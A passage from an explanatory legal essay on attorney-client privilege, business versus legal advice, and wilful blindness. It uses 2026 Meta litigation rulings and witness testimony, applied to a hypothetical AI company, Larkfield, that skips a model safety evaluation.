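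Larkfield can't use the confidentiality selectively, though. If its managers defend themselves by saying they relied in good faith on their lawyer, they will generally have to disclose what she told them. They therefore generally can't argue that her advice was sensible and balanced without letting the jury read it.

### When a lawyer is giving business advice

A plaintiff may not need the crime-fraud exception if the lawyer was not really giving legal advice. Federal courts in the Ninth Circuit look at the primary purpose of a communication. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers presided over the federal trial of the states' claims against Meta, which began in August 2026. According to the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026), she regarded a lawyer's comments on ongoing research as business advice, which is not confidential "even when it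 involves risk". She did protect one document that contained only a lawyer's legal opinion.

She also explained how a plaintiff could prove that a report was changed without seeing the legal advice behind the change. If a lawyer confidentially told a researcher to revise a report, and the company published the revised version, the researcher could still testify about what the original contained.

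On 25 August she overruled Kang and opened a chat from 7 July 2023 about a presentation for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Max Eulenstein, its head of product. The chat's date and subject match the last of the four documents. MLex (2026) reports that lawyers had been cutting figures from the slides, including one showing that teenagers saw eating-disorder content at 2.5 times the adult rate. An employee passed on an in-house lawyer's instruction to get the presentation "buttoned up" so that it created no litigation risk for either executive. "Apparently, we need to limit their exposure to this information," the employee wrote. She also guessed that the lawyers wanted no paper trail leading to executives who might have to testify.

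This resembles the arrangement in which a lawyer keeps the head of safety's 69% out of the chief executive's briefing. Mosseri told the jury that the chat was "all news to me" and that he had never encouraged people to bring him less information. If that is true, he avoided nothing himself, whatever his colleagues did. Francesco Fogu, the design director who had complained in the chat about the edits, testified that when the lawyers took material out of the start of the deck, his team put it back later on, and that the meeting led to new protections for teenagers. If so, the attempt to limit what the executives learned did not work very well. The explanation about a paper trail was also only a guess by someone who was not one of the lawyers.

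A similar dispute at Larkfield might turn on the lawyer's exact words. "A bad result would be legal notice" is about the company's legal position, and even Gonzalez Rogers might protect it. "Drop the test and keep the launch date" is a business decision, even though a lawyer made it. Real advice will often contain both, and judges would have to decide which sentences to protect.

Meta settled with the states the day after the chat became public. It will pay up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The judge immediately approved the deal, which also resolves the District of Columbia's claims, according to *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (Mealey's, 2026). Meta denied wrongdoing (Fortune, 2026). The settlement removed the most obvious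 opportunity for an appeals court to decide which judge had been right about the four documents.

Arguments about Meta's secrecy continued in the remaining lawsuits, and in September a federal judge ordered the company to reconsider its confidentiality claims over 300 documents. According to Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*, the plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege. The hats prove nothing about any particular document, but a judge may start to doubt genuine claims if staff copy a lawyer into every awkward message in the hope of hiding it.

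### What former employees can tell a jury

Witnesses can reveal some of what confidentiality hides. Jason Sattizahn studied safety in Meta's virtual-reality division until April 2024. In 2025 he told Congress that the company had introduced policies to "manipulate, control, and erase data". MLex (2026) describes his later testimony in two state trials. In New Mexico he said that a company lawyer was present "at every single stage of research" and had final authority over how he did it. In Tennessee he said that during a trip to Germany, Meta had asked him to delete data from surveys of families about child sexual exploitation.

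Meta rejected the 2025 claims as a false narrative built from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety.

Sattizahn's allegation that a lawyer decided how to do future research describes the kind of direction that the Los Angeles ruling protects, though Gonzalez Rogers might call it business advice. The alleged deletion of survey data falls outside that protection. It would also be poor evidence of ignorance, because whoever asks for a particular answer to be deleted probably knows what it was. At Larkfield, destroying a bad test result would be evidence of actual knowledge, so the prosecutor would not need to prove wilful blindness.

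Gonzalez Rogers noted that this witness was not a senior employee, doubted whether virtual-reality research was relevant to a case about Instagram and Facebook, and said that he could describe specific instances of interference but not condemn Meta's whole process. An engineer who left Larkfield would face the same limits. She could testify that she proposed a three-week cyber evaluation and that her manager said no, but not that the company never wanted to know anything, unless she had seen enough to support that claim.

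According to MLex, the states relied on company memos to argue both that Meta actually knew it had users under 13 and that it was wilfully blind to them. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, told the jury that the company took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to these children (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*).

Pleading actual knowledge and deliberate ignorance together is a sensible way to deal with uncertain evidence, and prosecutors did much the same with Bourke. A plaintiff suing Larkfield could argue that the chief executive had read the near-miss report and knew what the new model could do, or that he had strongly suspected it and cancelled the test. The second argument would still need evidence of what he suspected, which is difficult to provide. Béjar's phrase "Don't ask" describes a company's avoidance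 well, but a company can have that attitude without anyone in charge believing that the answer would be bad.
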